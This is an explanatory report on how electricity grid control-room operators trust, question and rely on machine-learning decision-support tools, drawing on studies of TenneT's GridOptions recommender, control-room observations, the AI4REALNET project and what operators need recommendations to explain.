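# How grid operators trust, question and rely on machine-learning decision support

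## Control-room work, machine-learning aids and the meaning of trust

An electricity transmission grid carries high-voltage power from generators to the towns, factories and local networks that use it. The company that runs the grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO), and its operators monitor and control the grid around the clock from a control room. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of those then overheats and disconnects, the failures can spread until a whole region loses power. Operators have used computers for decades, mostly to measure, display and simulate. Researchers and some TSOs have now begun to add decision-support tools that use machine learning, which finds patterns in past or simulated data. These tools use the patterns to forecast demand, judge whether the grid is secure or propose solutions to problems. Operators still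 make the decisions, so a tool's value depends on how they use its output. That is hard to understand without knowing how they work when they have no such tool.

### A shift in the control room

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes control-room work in North America. In a mid-sized control room, a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor face a wall-sized diagram of the grid. Their screens show thousands of measurements, which field equipment sends every few seconds. Operators can control some equipment from their desks through the same system, but a field crew has to drive to the rest and crank it by hand. A few functions are automatic, such as the loop that adjusts generator output, but people carry out most control actions and coordinate them by voice. Operators also receive information by voice,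 and *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008) lists staff at power plants and substations, line crews and neighbouring control rooms among their sources. On a bad day, the alarms alone are a burden. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour.

The main fixed task in monitoring is contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid could withstand equipment losses that have not happened yet. A contingency is the possible loss of a line, transformer, generator or other piece of equipment, and a grid has N-1 security if it would stay within its limits after losing any single element. The software takes the present state of the grid, removes one element, recalculates the power flows in the rest, checks the result against the limits, and repeats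 this for the next element. In the western United States, one run can cover more than 9,000 contingencies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, requires an assessment every 30 minutes. According to Anderson and colleagues, most utilities run one every five minutes so that they have time to repair the model if a calculation fails.

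Their worked example uses a synthetic grid with three parallel lines between Seattle and Renton. One line is out of service and the other two each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. An operator can estimate that if either line were lost, the other would have to carry 70% + 70% = 140% of its limit, would disconnect, and might start a cascade. The contingency analysis gives an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's estimate of 40%, and the operator acts before anything has failed.

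The action an operator takes to prevent or clear such a violation is called a remedial action. Operators customarily start with steps that cost the utility nothing, such as switching capacitors (which raise local voltage) or taking lines in or out of service. They then try steps that cost money, chiefly changing which generators run and at what output. If neither is enough and the danger is severe, they disconnect customers. Before acting, the operator looks for the cause, tests the proposed steps against the present state and other contingencies, and submits them to the reliability coordinator, a body with authority over a wider region. Breaching some limits could bring down the grid across a large area, and operators must clear those violations within 15 minutes. Engineers study these cases in advance and turn the results into written procedures. Operators also use checklists for jobs such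 as shift handover and restarting a grid after a blackout. Most US utilities' procedures tell operators not to correct low voltage by adjusting transformer taps (which set the ratio between a transformer's two voltages), because doing so tends to make a voltage collapse more likely.

In June 2022, a storm with high winds knocked out dozens of power lines in Ohio during a heat wave. Operators at the TSO and the reliability coordinator ran a contingency analysis five losses deep and ordered 500 megawatts of customer load disconnected to prevent a cascading failure. They stayed on the phone throughout, checking equipment ratings and comparing grid configurations before each control action.

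European accounts describe a similar method. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) write from inside the French TSO, RTE, where operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect (a topology action), alter production, trim consumption by a few per cent or use batteries. Operators mostly search this large set of options by hand, from experience, and check their choice in a simulator. Marot and colleagues describe them as highly trained engineers, whereas Anderson and colleagues say that US operators generally come from line and substation crews or from running naval reactors and shipboard power systems, and are sceptical of new technology. A result obtained with one group may therefore not carry over to the other. Little has been published on either group at work. One laboratory field study, *Understanding Cognitive and Collaborative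 Work*, observed 15 operators over about 90 hours, but Anderson and colleagues complain that much of what the industry knows about operators and new tools remains anecdotal.

### Why the operator stays accountable

In North America, an operator needs a certificate to run a control-room desk. NERC offers four examinations: reliability, transmission, balancing (matching generation to demand), and a combination of balancing, interchange and transmission. Operators maintain the certificate through continuing education every three years, and their company also trains them on its own network. Staff without a certificate may do reliability work only under direct supervision, and the certified operator at that position "has ultimate responsibility" for it under NERC's *PER-003-2*. Greitzer and Podmore note that operators also have the authority to shed load to clear a serious overload, and that NERC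 policy required them to correct violations quickly, regardless of economic cost.

Software cannot hold an operator's certificate or take responsibility for a decision. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose a language-model assistant for control rooms and keep a person in the final decision loop because the assistant "is not legally accountable". The operator's decision must also comply with NERC standards, which ran to 1,926 pages at the time, and with regional and company rules. An operator who follows a bad recommendation is as responsible for the result as if the idea had been their own, so they have good reason to want a recommendation they could defend afterwards. Refusing is not necessarily the safe choice, because the operator is also responsible for an overload that a rejected recommendation would have cleared.

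### Recognising a case and testing one response

The psychologist Gary Klein found that firefighters make decisions in a way he called recognition-primed decision making. An experienced person notices that a situation resembles earlier ones, which brings a plausible response to mind. They imagine carrying out that one response. If it seems to work, they go ahead with it. Otherwise they consider another, until they find one that is good enough. In textbook decision theory, by contrast, a person lists the options, scores them and picks the best.

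Greitzer and Podmore adapted the model to grid operators. Cues from displays, alarms and telephone calls suggest a pattern, such as weak voltages in an area. The operator builds a story about what is happening and what will happen next, and checks it with simple rules, such as whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. The pattern also brings to mind an action script, such as switching in a capacitor, which the operator tests by mental simulation. Experienced operators can usually predict the direction of an effect, but its size is much harder to judge when the grid is in an unusual state. If there is time, they can estimate it by saving a snapshot of the grid and trying the action on it in a study tool.

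Operators handle unfamiliar cases more slowly. With no pattern to match, they have to diagnose the problem piece by piece, ask colleagues, or adjust the system a little at a time and watch how it responds. Recognition can also fail when a case only looks familiar. Marot and colleagues warn that intuition makes experts fast but can leave them overconfident and blind to an unusual detail, and they think an assistant could help with this.

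How well the model describes real shifts is less certain than its popularity suggests. Greitzer and Podmore illustrated it on a simulated restoration after a blackout, using a script of operator conversations written by industry experts. This shows that the model can be used to organise experts' accounts of the job, but not that operators on duty decide this way. The model still matters for tool design, because a recommender that supplies a finished action skips the recognition that normally leads to one, and the operator has to work out afterwards why the action makes sense. Anderson and colleagues expect that operators will not use a tool if its logic or display does not support their way of deciding.

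### Four kinds of machine-learning aid

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, identifies forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, used to schedule generation and price energy, as the notable form of machine assistance already in use.

Security assessment means judging whether a grid state would survive a set of contingencies. Machine learning can approximate it much faster than a full calculation, and researchers have proposed artificial-intelligence methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s. Yet in 2024 Anderson and colleagues believed that "few (if any)" had reached utility control rooms. They explained that the grid's layout keeps changing, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

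Action recommenders, which propose remedial actions, have only just begun to reach operators. One of them, GridOptions, sets out evidence for and against several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO control room. Others, such as the neural-network recommender ACAT, are at an early experimental stage.

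Language-model assistants answer questions in ordinary language about alarms, procedures and grid data. The publicly documented ones are still research prototypes. Kroposki presented eGridGPT and a related alarm assistant as work in progress in December 2025. *Real Time Operations*, from the US electricity research institute EPRI, lists a prototype for querying alarm data that EPRI planned to try on real data in 2025. Kroposki also says that NERC's security rules currently allow no cloud service, so a model has to run on the utility's own machines.

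The paper by Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes out of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI in the operation of electricity grids, railways and air traffic. RTE and the TSO TenneT take part, and the Portuguese institute INESC TEC leads the project. According to INESC TEC's *Artificial Intelligence and humans collaborate to increase safety of critical infrastructures* (2023), the 17 partners received close to €4 million from the European Union and €2 million from the Swiss government. The project began in October 2023 and is planned to last 42 months. Politecnico di Milano's *AI4REALNET* page describes three levels of control. At the first, people keep full control and AI assists them; at the second, people and AI learn from each other; at the third, AI takes full control after people have certified it as trustworthy. CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*,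 the European Commission's fact sheet on the project, makes clear that human supervision is planned even at the third level. Only the first level is plainly decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the partners had drawn up a test protocol with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios by September 2025.

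### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In their 2004 review of trust in automation, Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, though people in the industry often say operators "trust" a tool when they mean that operators use it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage* gives their definition of trust as a belief that a technology will help a person reach their goals when uncertainty and complexity are high. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the observable act of following the tool's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may distrust a wind forecast but schedule by it because there is no other. Another may trust a recommender but decline its proposal because a crew is working on the line in question. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from a log of accepted recommendations, or reliance from a trust questionnaire.

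Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on present circumstances, so the same operator may accept a forecast on a mild afternoon and doubt it as a storm comes in. Learned trust is the operator's evaluation of a particular system, based on past experience and the current encounter. An hour-long experiment can capture only the beginning of learned trust, which matters because operators who adopt a tool will use it for years.

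Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the tool is right. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator follows the output | Operator rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance: the proposed switching clears the overload | Under-reliance: a sound proposal goes unused |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance: the proposed switching overloads another line | Appropriate rejection: the operator spots the fault and does something else |

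The table simplifies control-room decisions. Grid problems seldom have a single correct answer, which *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage* identifies as a major difficulty in scoring performance. An operator who rejects a sound proposal and clears the overload in another sound way counts as under-reliant but may have lost nothing. The two errors also trade off against each other. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts everything makes five errors of over-reliance and none of under-reliance. A warier colleague might catch four of the five bad proposals but reject ten good ones, making eleven errors. Which operator serves the grid better depends on how much harm each error does, and losing a few minutes does far more harm when the limit is 15.

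Automation bias, a narrower idea than over-reliance, means using a tool's output in place of one's own checking. An operator who checks a proposal carefully, finds no fault and causes a problem by following it has over-relied on it without showing automation bias. Accepting a proposal unread is automation bias even when the proposal is correct.

When the bias causes harm, the error is one of omission or commission. An omission error is a problem missed because the tool gave no warning. For the Seattle–Renton lines, a machine-learning screening tool whose training data included no cases without the third line might list no harmful contingency, and an operator who saw the empty list might not do the calculation that gives 140%. A commission error is a wrong action taken on the tool's advice. For example, a recommender might propose adjusting transformer taps to raise a sagging voltage, and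 the operator might do so even though the company's manual forbids it, bringing the area closer to collapse.

In both cases, the information that would have prevented the error was available to the operator on the screen or in the manual, but using it takes practice. Marot and colleagues fear that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations will gradually lose their knowledge of their own part of the grid, which could be catastrophic when the tool fails. They want operators to keep solving problems by hand as part of regular training.

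## How operators work through a recommendation before acting on it

At TenneT, the TSO for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, operators can consult the GridOptions tool before they decide how to relieve congestion. A line or transformer is congested when the power flowing through it is near or above its limit. GridOptions proposes topology actions, which here are changes to the connections inside substations. These changes cost almost nothing, but there are too many possible combinations to search by hand. Ten switches that can each be open or closed allow 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) write in *GridOptions Tool* that TSOs still leave most topology actions unused because there are so many combinations.

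Several publications call GridOptions the first tool of its kind in a control room, but they are not independent. Jan Viebahn of TenneT is the lead author of the tool's paper and a co-author of the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites the tool's paper for the claim. Viebahn also led the user study described below, so most of what is known about operators and GridOptions comes from people with a stake in it.

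### From a forecast to several strategies

A separate program, PowerFactory, forecasts the load on the grid's lines over the coming hours. GridOptions uses those forecasts to look for congestion up to 24 hours ahead, then searches for strategies, which are sets of switching actions that would prevent it. Koster (2025) lists the objectives of this search in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written in Delft with TenneT's support. One objective is to keep line loadings low, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any single element. The others are to keep plans simple, with few switching times, few departures from the usual layout and small changes from one layout to the next. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), which Viebahn also co-wrote, uses a similar list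 for a related planning method and describes it as the criteria that TSOs apply in practice.

These aims conflict because the plan that lowers the loadings most may need the most switching. The invented figures below show how a search can handle this conflict. Without action, the worst-loaded line would reach 118% of its limit after the loss of a single grid component.

| Strategy | Worst line loading after a single loss | Switching actions | Substations changed |
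|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 2 | North |
| B | 84% | 6 | North and East |
| C | 99% | 5 | North |
| D | 98% | 4 | West |

C is unnecessary because A changes the same substation, leaves lower loadings and takes fewer actions. Choosing between A and B is a matter of judgement, because B gives more margin and A is quicker to carry out. D does slightly worse than A on both margin and speed, so a search based only on loadings and switching would discard it too. GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good solutions that differ from each other. Such a search could keep D because D leaves the North substation unchanged, which is useful if a crew is working there.

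Koster describes GridOptions as a preprogrammed optimisation algorithm, although he and its developers also call it AI. It is not machine learning in the usual sense, so evidence about it is more relevant to how operators handle recommendations in general than to how they handle a model that has learned from data and whose output is hard to explain.

### Evidence for and against each option

Many recommenders give one answer, which the operator can accept or reject. According to Koster's summary, Tim Miller argued against this arrangement in 2023 because people tend either to ignore the explanation that comes with the answer or to trust it blindly. Miller proposed that a tool should present evidence for and against a range of options and leave the judgement to the person, an approach he called evaluative AI. In GridOptions, the evidence consists mostly of figures. In the example above, the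 84% loading counts in favour of B and the six switching actions count against it.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, expect that showing operators several strategies will reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues make the same claim. The reasoning seems to be that operators have to compare the strategies to choose one, and may find a fault while doing so. An operator who dislikes one strategy also has less reason to give up on the tool, because another may work better.

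Neither effect is guaranteed. A hurried operator can take the top row of the table every time. The strategies also share one forecast, so if it is wrong they may all fail, and comparing them will not reveal the error. If none of them suits, the operator cannot request another, because the current version only sends periodic reports. Comparing options also goes against the habit Klein described of testing one response at a time. The comparison may be easier with GridOptions than in an emergency, since the congestion is usually still hours away.

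### Twenty steps from opening the tool to the switches

Viebahn and colleagues recorded three of TenneT's senior operators using the tool in the control room. They coded the recordings with the Joint Control Framework, a method published by Lundberg and Johansson in 2021. It places everything that a person or machine perceives, decides or does on a timeline and gives each point a level of abstraction. The lowest level is physical, such as the position of a breaker. The next levels, in ascending order, are the implementation of a specific plan, generic plans that an operator can reuse, values such as safety and efficiency, and the operator's goals. The top level is the frame, which is the kind of situation the operator believes they are facing. The coding produced one pattern of 20 steps in three stages.

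In the first stage, the start, the operator decides to analyse the next day's congestion (step 1), opens GridOptions (2), decides which day and which version of the data to use (3), and selects that data (4). Step 4 determines the contents of every later screen, because all the operator's other actions only open different views of the same data. An operator who selected an outdated forecast would see a consistent but wrong picture for the remaining 16 steps.

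In the second stage, problem identification, the operator studies the default strategy, which is the plan without any of the tool's proposals. A summary table (5) shows which hours are congested (6). The operator decides to look closer (7) and opens a detailed table of power flows (8), which shows which grid elements are overloaded (9) and how badly compared with each other (10). Unlike a recommender that opens with a finished action, GridOptions has the operator make this first check of line loadings and diagnose the problem before looking at any proposal.

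Problem solving begins when the operator decides that remedial actions are needed (11) and adds the tool's strategies to the summary table (12). The operator reads through them (13), identifies the best one (14) and chooses to see more detail (15). The detailed table opens again (16), now showing the loadings the strategy would produce. The operator looks at specific elements (17) and how heavily loaded they would be (18). The operator can compare these loadings with those from steps 9 and 10 to see whether the strategy would remove the overload and whether it would overload another line instead. Finally, the operator opens a drawing of the substation (19) to see the exact switching actions (20).

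As recorded, operators compare the strategies only in summary, pick a favourite at step 14 and then examine its details. This is closer to how Klein's expert decides than to weighing the full evidence for every option. It may still be a sensible way to use the tool, provided the summary table does not hide a serious drawback of the favourite or a strength of another strategy.

Every check in the pattern also uses figures from GridOptions. The pattern includes no step where the operator runs a separate study or consults a colleague, perhaps because the researchers coded only the interaction with the tool. An operator following the 20 steps can find a strategy that fails by the tool's own calculations, but is much less likely to find a mistake in those calculations or in the forecast behind them. The operator would have to recognise such a mistake from experience.

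Viebahn and colleagues scored the pattern 100 out of 100 for matching the designers' intended sequence and 99.3 for consistency among the three operators. The only deviation was that operators sometimes skipped steps 19 and 20 because they already knew which switches to change. These scores show that the screens lead operators through the intended sequence, but they do not measure judgement, since an operator who followed all 20 steps and chose a harmful strategy would score the same. Leaving out the substation drawing saves an expert time when the strategy really is the familiar one, but if it differs by a single switch, the operator has skipped the screen that would have shown the difference.

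### The user study

The recordings were part of a larger user study. All eight people who used GridOptions at the time took part, and all were senior operators at TenneT. Senior operators oversee the whole grid and handle difficult congestion, while regional operators look after switching and maintenance in one area. Koster reports that many TenneT operators started out in field work at substations, and that only a small number have university degrees.

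In the first round, the researchers met each of the eight operators in the control room, where the operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and did 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers marked each task as failed, completed with help or completed without help. Nobody failed a task, and four operators completed all 11 without difficulty. Two needed to ask a question only at the end, in the tasks on substation drawings, which operators use to find the exact switching actions in their last check before acting. The other two asked for help more often.

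For the second round, Viebahn and colleagues selected three of the eight participants. Two had done excellently in the first round, so unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect their results. The third had done less well and was included to see whether that made any difference. The researchers recorded all three as they carried out a few broader tasks in their own way. Afterwards the participants filled in standard questionnaires on workload (NASA-TLX) and usability.

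| Measure | Score out of 100 | Senior operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Match with the intended interaction pattern | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency among operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The whole user group took part in the first round, so its scores for task success and trust do not depend on who volunteered, but they come from only eight people at one company. Viebahn and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.1 for task success, but it must be at least 10 if four of the eight operators scored 100 and the average was 90. The 6.1 may be a different measure of spread, in which case the small standard deviation of 2.0 reported for trust may be one too.

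The trust score is the hardest to interpret because it combines operators' general attitude to AI with their experience of GridOptions. The questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision-support tools in general, familiarity with them, and willingness to use this one daily. Viebahn and colleagues call the result moderate and describe the group as rather conservative, with little experience of AI tools, a neutral view of relying on AI and varied opinions on how much transparency they need. Most were still positive about what AI could do for their work. The study measured trust only once, so it cannot show whether using the tool raised it, and Viebahn and colleagues leave that question open.

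A workload of exactly zero is hard to take literally, since reading power-flow tables and choosing a strategy must require some mental effort. The score may reflect a floor effect, in which the three operators found the tasks so easy that they chose the bottom of the scale, where the questionnaire can't distinguish light work from none. Two of them took part because they had already mastered the tool. Viebahn and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of minimal workload, though they accept that a more stressful situation might produce a different one. They also want to use the scores as a baseline for later versions of the tool, but the workload baseline can only show an increase because no later version can score below zero.

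The usability score is high, but the three operators gave only 3 or 4 out of 5 to the statement that the tool was well integrated. That fits what Koster saw on his visits to the control room, where operators constantly moved between programs for live measurements, forecasts, market prices, maintenance and weather to form a single picture.

The most serious gap is in the evidence that GridOptions reduces over-reliance, because the operators never encountered a poor solution from the tool and so had no chance to follow or spot bad advice. The study also didn't measure how often they rejected a sound strategy, which leaves under-reliance untested. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with a poor solution. They also point out that people with less trust might behave differently, and that operators would be expected to check the AI more when their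 workload is so light. The operators made too few slips for the study to show how well they recover from one.

### An overload that the forecast missed

Koster's thesis shows how operators make the same kind of decision when the tools have not prepared it. He spent two half-shifts in a TenneT control room for the 110 and 150 kilovolt grid, where he observed eight operators and spoke with four of them, two senior and two regional. He asked them to think aloud when they had time and took notes by hand. His account is exploratory, with no systematic coding and only one working day of material, but it follows one real overload from beginning to end.

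The loading of one connection rose to 110%. Before intervening, the operator checked the grid map for nearby equipment that could provide relief and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120% and the alarms went off, he devised two ways to reroute the power and ran a contingency study on each, but neither was good enough. Redispatch, in which the TSO pays producers to change their output, would take too long, and a forced shutdown was risky. He then saw that he could isolate a section of the grid. A study confirmed that this would clear the overload but temporarily leave the section without N-1 security. He accepted that and passed on the switching sequence.

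With the grid stable, the operator arranged redispatch to cover a surplus of 50 megawatts, which required two producers. While he waited, he searched for the cause and found a facility that had declared zero output but was generating 70 megawatts.

GridOptions takes its loadings from the forecast, so it could hardly have offered a strategy for an overload that was not in the forecast. The operator relied on actions he already knew and on contingency studies, and he tested his ideas before acting on them. Koster found that operators generally checked both their systems' output and their own choices before deciding, because they bear the responsibility. This checking takes time, during which the grid stays at risk. Koster also noticed that once a congestion event began, operators attended to almost nothing else, and some watched only the bar chart of line loadings. An operator whose attention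 has narrowed this much is unlikely to work through 20 steps and compare strategies.

### Designs for different amounts of time

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) start from this problem in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. In two think-aloud sessions in TenneT's control room, apparently the visits that the thesis describes, they found that how senior and regional operators decide depends on how much time they have and how far they can rely on the forecast. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the forecast may still change, but only minutes to respond in real time, when they know what is happening. Koster and colleagues conclude that a tool should work differently in these two situations. They propose three forms of interaction that also let the operator steer the search, which today's GridOptions does not allow.

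In their real-time design, the tool detects an unexpected outage and alerts the operator, who looks at the existing plans and then narrows the search, for example to one region and less than five minutes of computing. The tool tests its options against the loss of two elements rather than one and displays the trade-offs, and the operator chooses a single plan. The operator's knowledge of where to look makes the process fast, so the design makes little provision for studying alternatives.

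For congestion expected later the same day, the operator and the tool build a plan in rounds. If one substation layout appears in most of the good strategies, for example, the operator fixes that layout and asks the tool to search for a second substation to go with it. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both and requests another search. The result is a staggered plan, with further actions in reserve in case the congestion gets worse. The tool then tests the plan against each new forecast and alerts the operator if the plan is no longer enough. This design would address one complaint about the current tool by letting operators ask for a better strategy when they think every one on offer is flawed. But it could also miss the best solution, because a search confined to the operator's hunch will only return options that fit it.

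The day-ahead design is for exploration. The tool displays four forecasts that all show congestion but differ on where it will occur and how severe it will be. The operator selects two that differ, has the tool find strategies for each, and then has it test each set against the other forecast. A strategy that works under both is more robust than one that works perfectly under a single forecast, which may be wrong. The operator still keeps the plan under observation instead of carrying it out, because an action taken a day early may turn out to be unnecessary.

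Koster and colleagues also drew an interface that combines the three on a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. Operators could pin strategies to the timeline and see how well each one still works as new forecasts come in. In the thesis version, they could also go back through earlier forecasts to see when a strategy began to become less effective. That would address a fault in the 20-step pattern, where the operator sees only one forecast at a time and can't see how it has changed.

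The think-aloud sessions informed the designs, but Koster and colleagues report no tests of the designs with operators. According to the thesis, staff shortages left operators with little time, and Koster thought a mock-up test would be of little value until the functions behind the screens existed. Instead, he held two 60-minute online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher who specialises in control rooms and one with the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Both liked the timeline and judged the design feasible, but the researcher found the panel for managing optimisation reports confusing and of little direct use for decisions.

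The lead engineer questioned the central idea, doubting that operators needed so much control over the search. He thought an optimisation tool should ideally do a perfect job by itself once someone has set the right constraints. Koster replied that people should stay involved as evaluators, partly because they lose their skills if they only watch. The disagreement affects reliance because an operator who has built a plan over several rounds will probably know its weak points, while one who receives a finished plan has to find them afterwards, with less time. Neither evaluation session included an operator who would have to use the tool on a shift, so the sessions could not settle the disagreement.

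## What operators want a recommendation to explain

An explanation is useful to an operator if it helps them find a plan's weak points while there is still time to act. People mean different things by "explanation", though. An engineer improving a model may want to know which inputs pushed its output up or down, while an operator about to open a circuit breaker is more likely to wonder where the power will go instead. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that operators are typically not computer scientists and may not need to understand the algorithm, as long as its actions are safe. Technical staff and policymakers may need to know more about how it works, and managers or regulators may have to reconstruct a decision after an accident.

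An operator can establish that an action is safe only by checking it or by taking someone's word for it, so the useful explanations are mostly those that make checking easier.

### What operators have said and what designers have assumed

The most direct evidence comes from the eight operators whom Koster observed at TenneT. The complaints he reports were about data. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours and soon went out of date, which limited their use in real time, and operators wanted better data more often. Koster inferred their need for reasons mainly from what they did. The forecasts did not indicate why a problem would occur, so operators pieced together a cause from the weather, maintenance schedules and changes in demand. They lacked an explanation of the overload itself, even before anyone recommended an action. A tool that justified its recommendation but did not explain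 the overload would still leave them to work out the cause themselves.

Koster's longer list of needs comes instead from scenarios that he and control-room experts wrote for his three designs. Data scientists and lead engineers from the GridOptions project checked that the scenarios were realistic. Koster then went through them line by line and worked out what the operator in each would need, such as a way to compare strategies or a notice that a forecast had changed. These are reasonable guesses, but he inferred them from fictional operators.

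The European project AI4REALNET gathered its requirements from companies. According to Mussi and colleagues, the partners described and analysed scenarios in a joint workshop with representatives of RTE, TenneT, two railway companies and the Portuguese air traffic service. They report the results as features the three industries share, including time pressure, conflicting objectives and uncertain forecasts, but do not say whether any of the representatives worked shifts in a control room. The partners also assessed the use cases against a European checklist for trustworthy AI, which produced requirements for resistance to cyberattack, clear notices to the operator when something goes wrong, and a way to return to manual control. These requirements are sensible, but none specifies what an operator should see beside a proposed switching action.

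The project's main document on the subject is the deliverable *AI4REALNET framework and use cases*. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes it as a qualitative account of how people make decisions in practice, with requirements for AI-based systems, use cases and performance indicators. AI4REALNET's summary, *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, says the use cases replicate real operating scenarios involving operators. Neither description attributes a requirement to an operator. The project's questionnaire, *Industry-driven use cases*, invites stakeholders to suggest improvements to the operator's role, name missing threats and add requirements. Respondents could use it to request a particular kind of explanation, but none of its questions is about explanations.

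Explanation has nevertheless become a selling point. CORDIS lists transparency and explainability among the performance indicators for the project's hypervision tool, which combines recommendations and grid views in one interface. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, claims that AINETUS, an assistant that grew out of the project, has explainability and uncertainty estimates "embedded throughout". These statements describe what the developers have built or hope to build. An operator could get a good explanation of this kind with every recommendation and still not learn whether the tool had taken the crew at the substation into account.

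Like grid operation, air traffic control relies on certified people to make urgent decisions about a network. In AI4REALNET's air traffic use case, a supervisor decides when to split or merge sectors of airspace. At the lower levels of automation, the supervisor can assess the tool's proposal, ask for an explanation and change the plan. This use case is also a design, so it doesn't show what supervisors want, and even a firm finding about them might not apply to grid operators. A sector plan works only if the controllers on duty can handle the traffic, so its explanation has to cover workload and staffing. The effect of a switching action depends mainly on physics. A grid operator can calculate that effect in a separate study, and so may care more about a tool's numbers than its reasons.

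### Six questions about a recommended action

The table sorts the needs by the question an operator might ask, which makes them easier to compare. The last column gives the reason for thinking that operators have each need.

| Question | What the tool must compute | What it must show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the grid look like after the action? | Power flows with the action in place, both intact and after each single loss | Loadings before and after, including those that rise | Operators at TenneT run such studies themselves |
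| Why this action and not my usual one? | The same flows for the operator's own plan | Differences in margin, cost, switching and speed | Designers' proposals |
| What happens if the forecast is wrong? | Results under other forecasts, and the error at which the plan fails | The remaining margin in megawatts | Operators' complaints about forecasts; the remedy is the designers' |
| Has this worked before? | A search for similar past cases | Date, conditions, result and differences from today | Designers' proposals for keeping a history |
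| Which limits did the tool check? | A record of every limit and contingency tested | What passed, what failed and what the tool left out | Inferred from operators' cross-checking |
| How long do I have? | The deadline minus the time the action takes | A clock time for each option | AI4REALNET's grid use case |

The evidence is strongest that operators want to see the state of the grid after a recommended action, because they already go to some trouble to find it out. Koster calls contingency studies their main means of testing their own hypotheses about the grid. A recommender that has searched thousands of actions with a fast learned approximation can run the full calculation on the few it displays, and should make clear which method produced each number. It must also show effects outside the operator's own area, because switching actions on the Dutch 150 kilovolt grid can change congestion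 on the 380 kilovolt grid, which a different control room runs.

Koster found that operators at TenneT may knowingly let a line's loading in the N-1 calculation reach 100 to 120% for a while, accepting that certain failures during that time would cause an overload. They allow more leeway on overhead lines, which cool in the air, than on underground cables. A tool that rejects everything above 100% may therefore hide an action that the operator would have accepted. A tool that reports "all limits met" may have checked only how hot the lines get, although Mussi and colleagues point out that voltage and stability also restrict how much power a grid can carry.

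Other restrictions do not appear in a power-flow calculation. Operators have to coordinate with people on site before they move a switch, because the equipment could endanger a maintenance crew nearby. When the grid is in what TenneT calls the alert state, operators can ask producers to reduce output and offer payment if they refuse, but can order a reduction only in an emergency. A proposal to cut a plant's output by 50 megawatts may therefore be electrically sound but impossible to carry out in time. A list of what the tool did not check would probably be short, and more useful than a long list of its checks.

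Sometimes the operator's usual response to congestion is to wait. TenneT's operators look at electricity prices, and if a low price will soon lead producers to cut output, they may let the market clear the congestion. A tool that compares only its own switching plans doesn't explain why acting is better than waiting. Mussi and colleagues suggest using the levels of abstraction in the Joint Control Framework to decide what else an explanation should include. Viebahn and colleagues used the same framework to analyse how operators worked with GridOptions. If the tool presents a plan, the explanation may also need to cover the trade-offs and goals at the levels above it and the practical constraints on carrying it out at the levels below. For a switching plan, it might include the payment to a producer that the plan avoids, the extra wear on the switches, and the pause one breaker needs before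 it can operate again.

Knowing how large a forecast error would make a plan fail helps an operator more than a general warning of uncertainty. An operator who knows that a plan will work unless wind output is 30 megawatts above forecast can watch for that. A confidence score is different because it describes how likely the tool is to be right.

Past cases are attractive evidence because operators already follow problems over time. Koster describes how they treat each problem as an open case until it is resolved, sometimes using a notepad, and his proposed dashboard would keep their earlier studies. AI4REALNET's prototype assistant has a timeline of events for a similar purpose. Storing past cases is easier than finding one that matches the current situation. The same switching at the same substation may work in March with every line in service and fail in October with one out for repair.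 The record also shows only what happened after operators acted, not what would have happened otherwise, and some of the overloads they acted on would have cleared anyway.

The question of time has the most exact answer. Mussi and colleagues define the Last Time To Decide as the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

Last Time To Decide = deadline − lead time of the action

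If a line will overheat and disconnect at 15:20 and a switching sequence takes 12 minutes, the operator must start the sequence by 15:08. Each option has its own deadline, which can pass while the operator is still reading about it.

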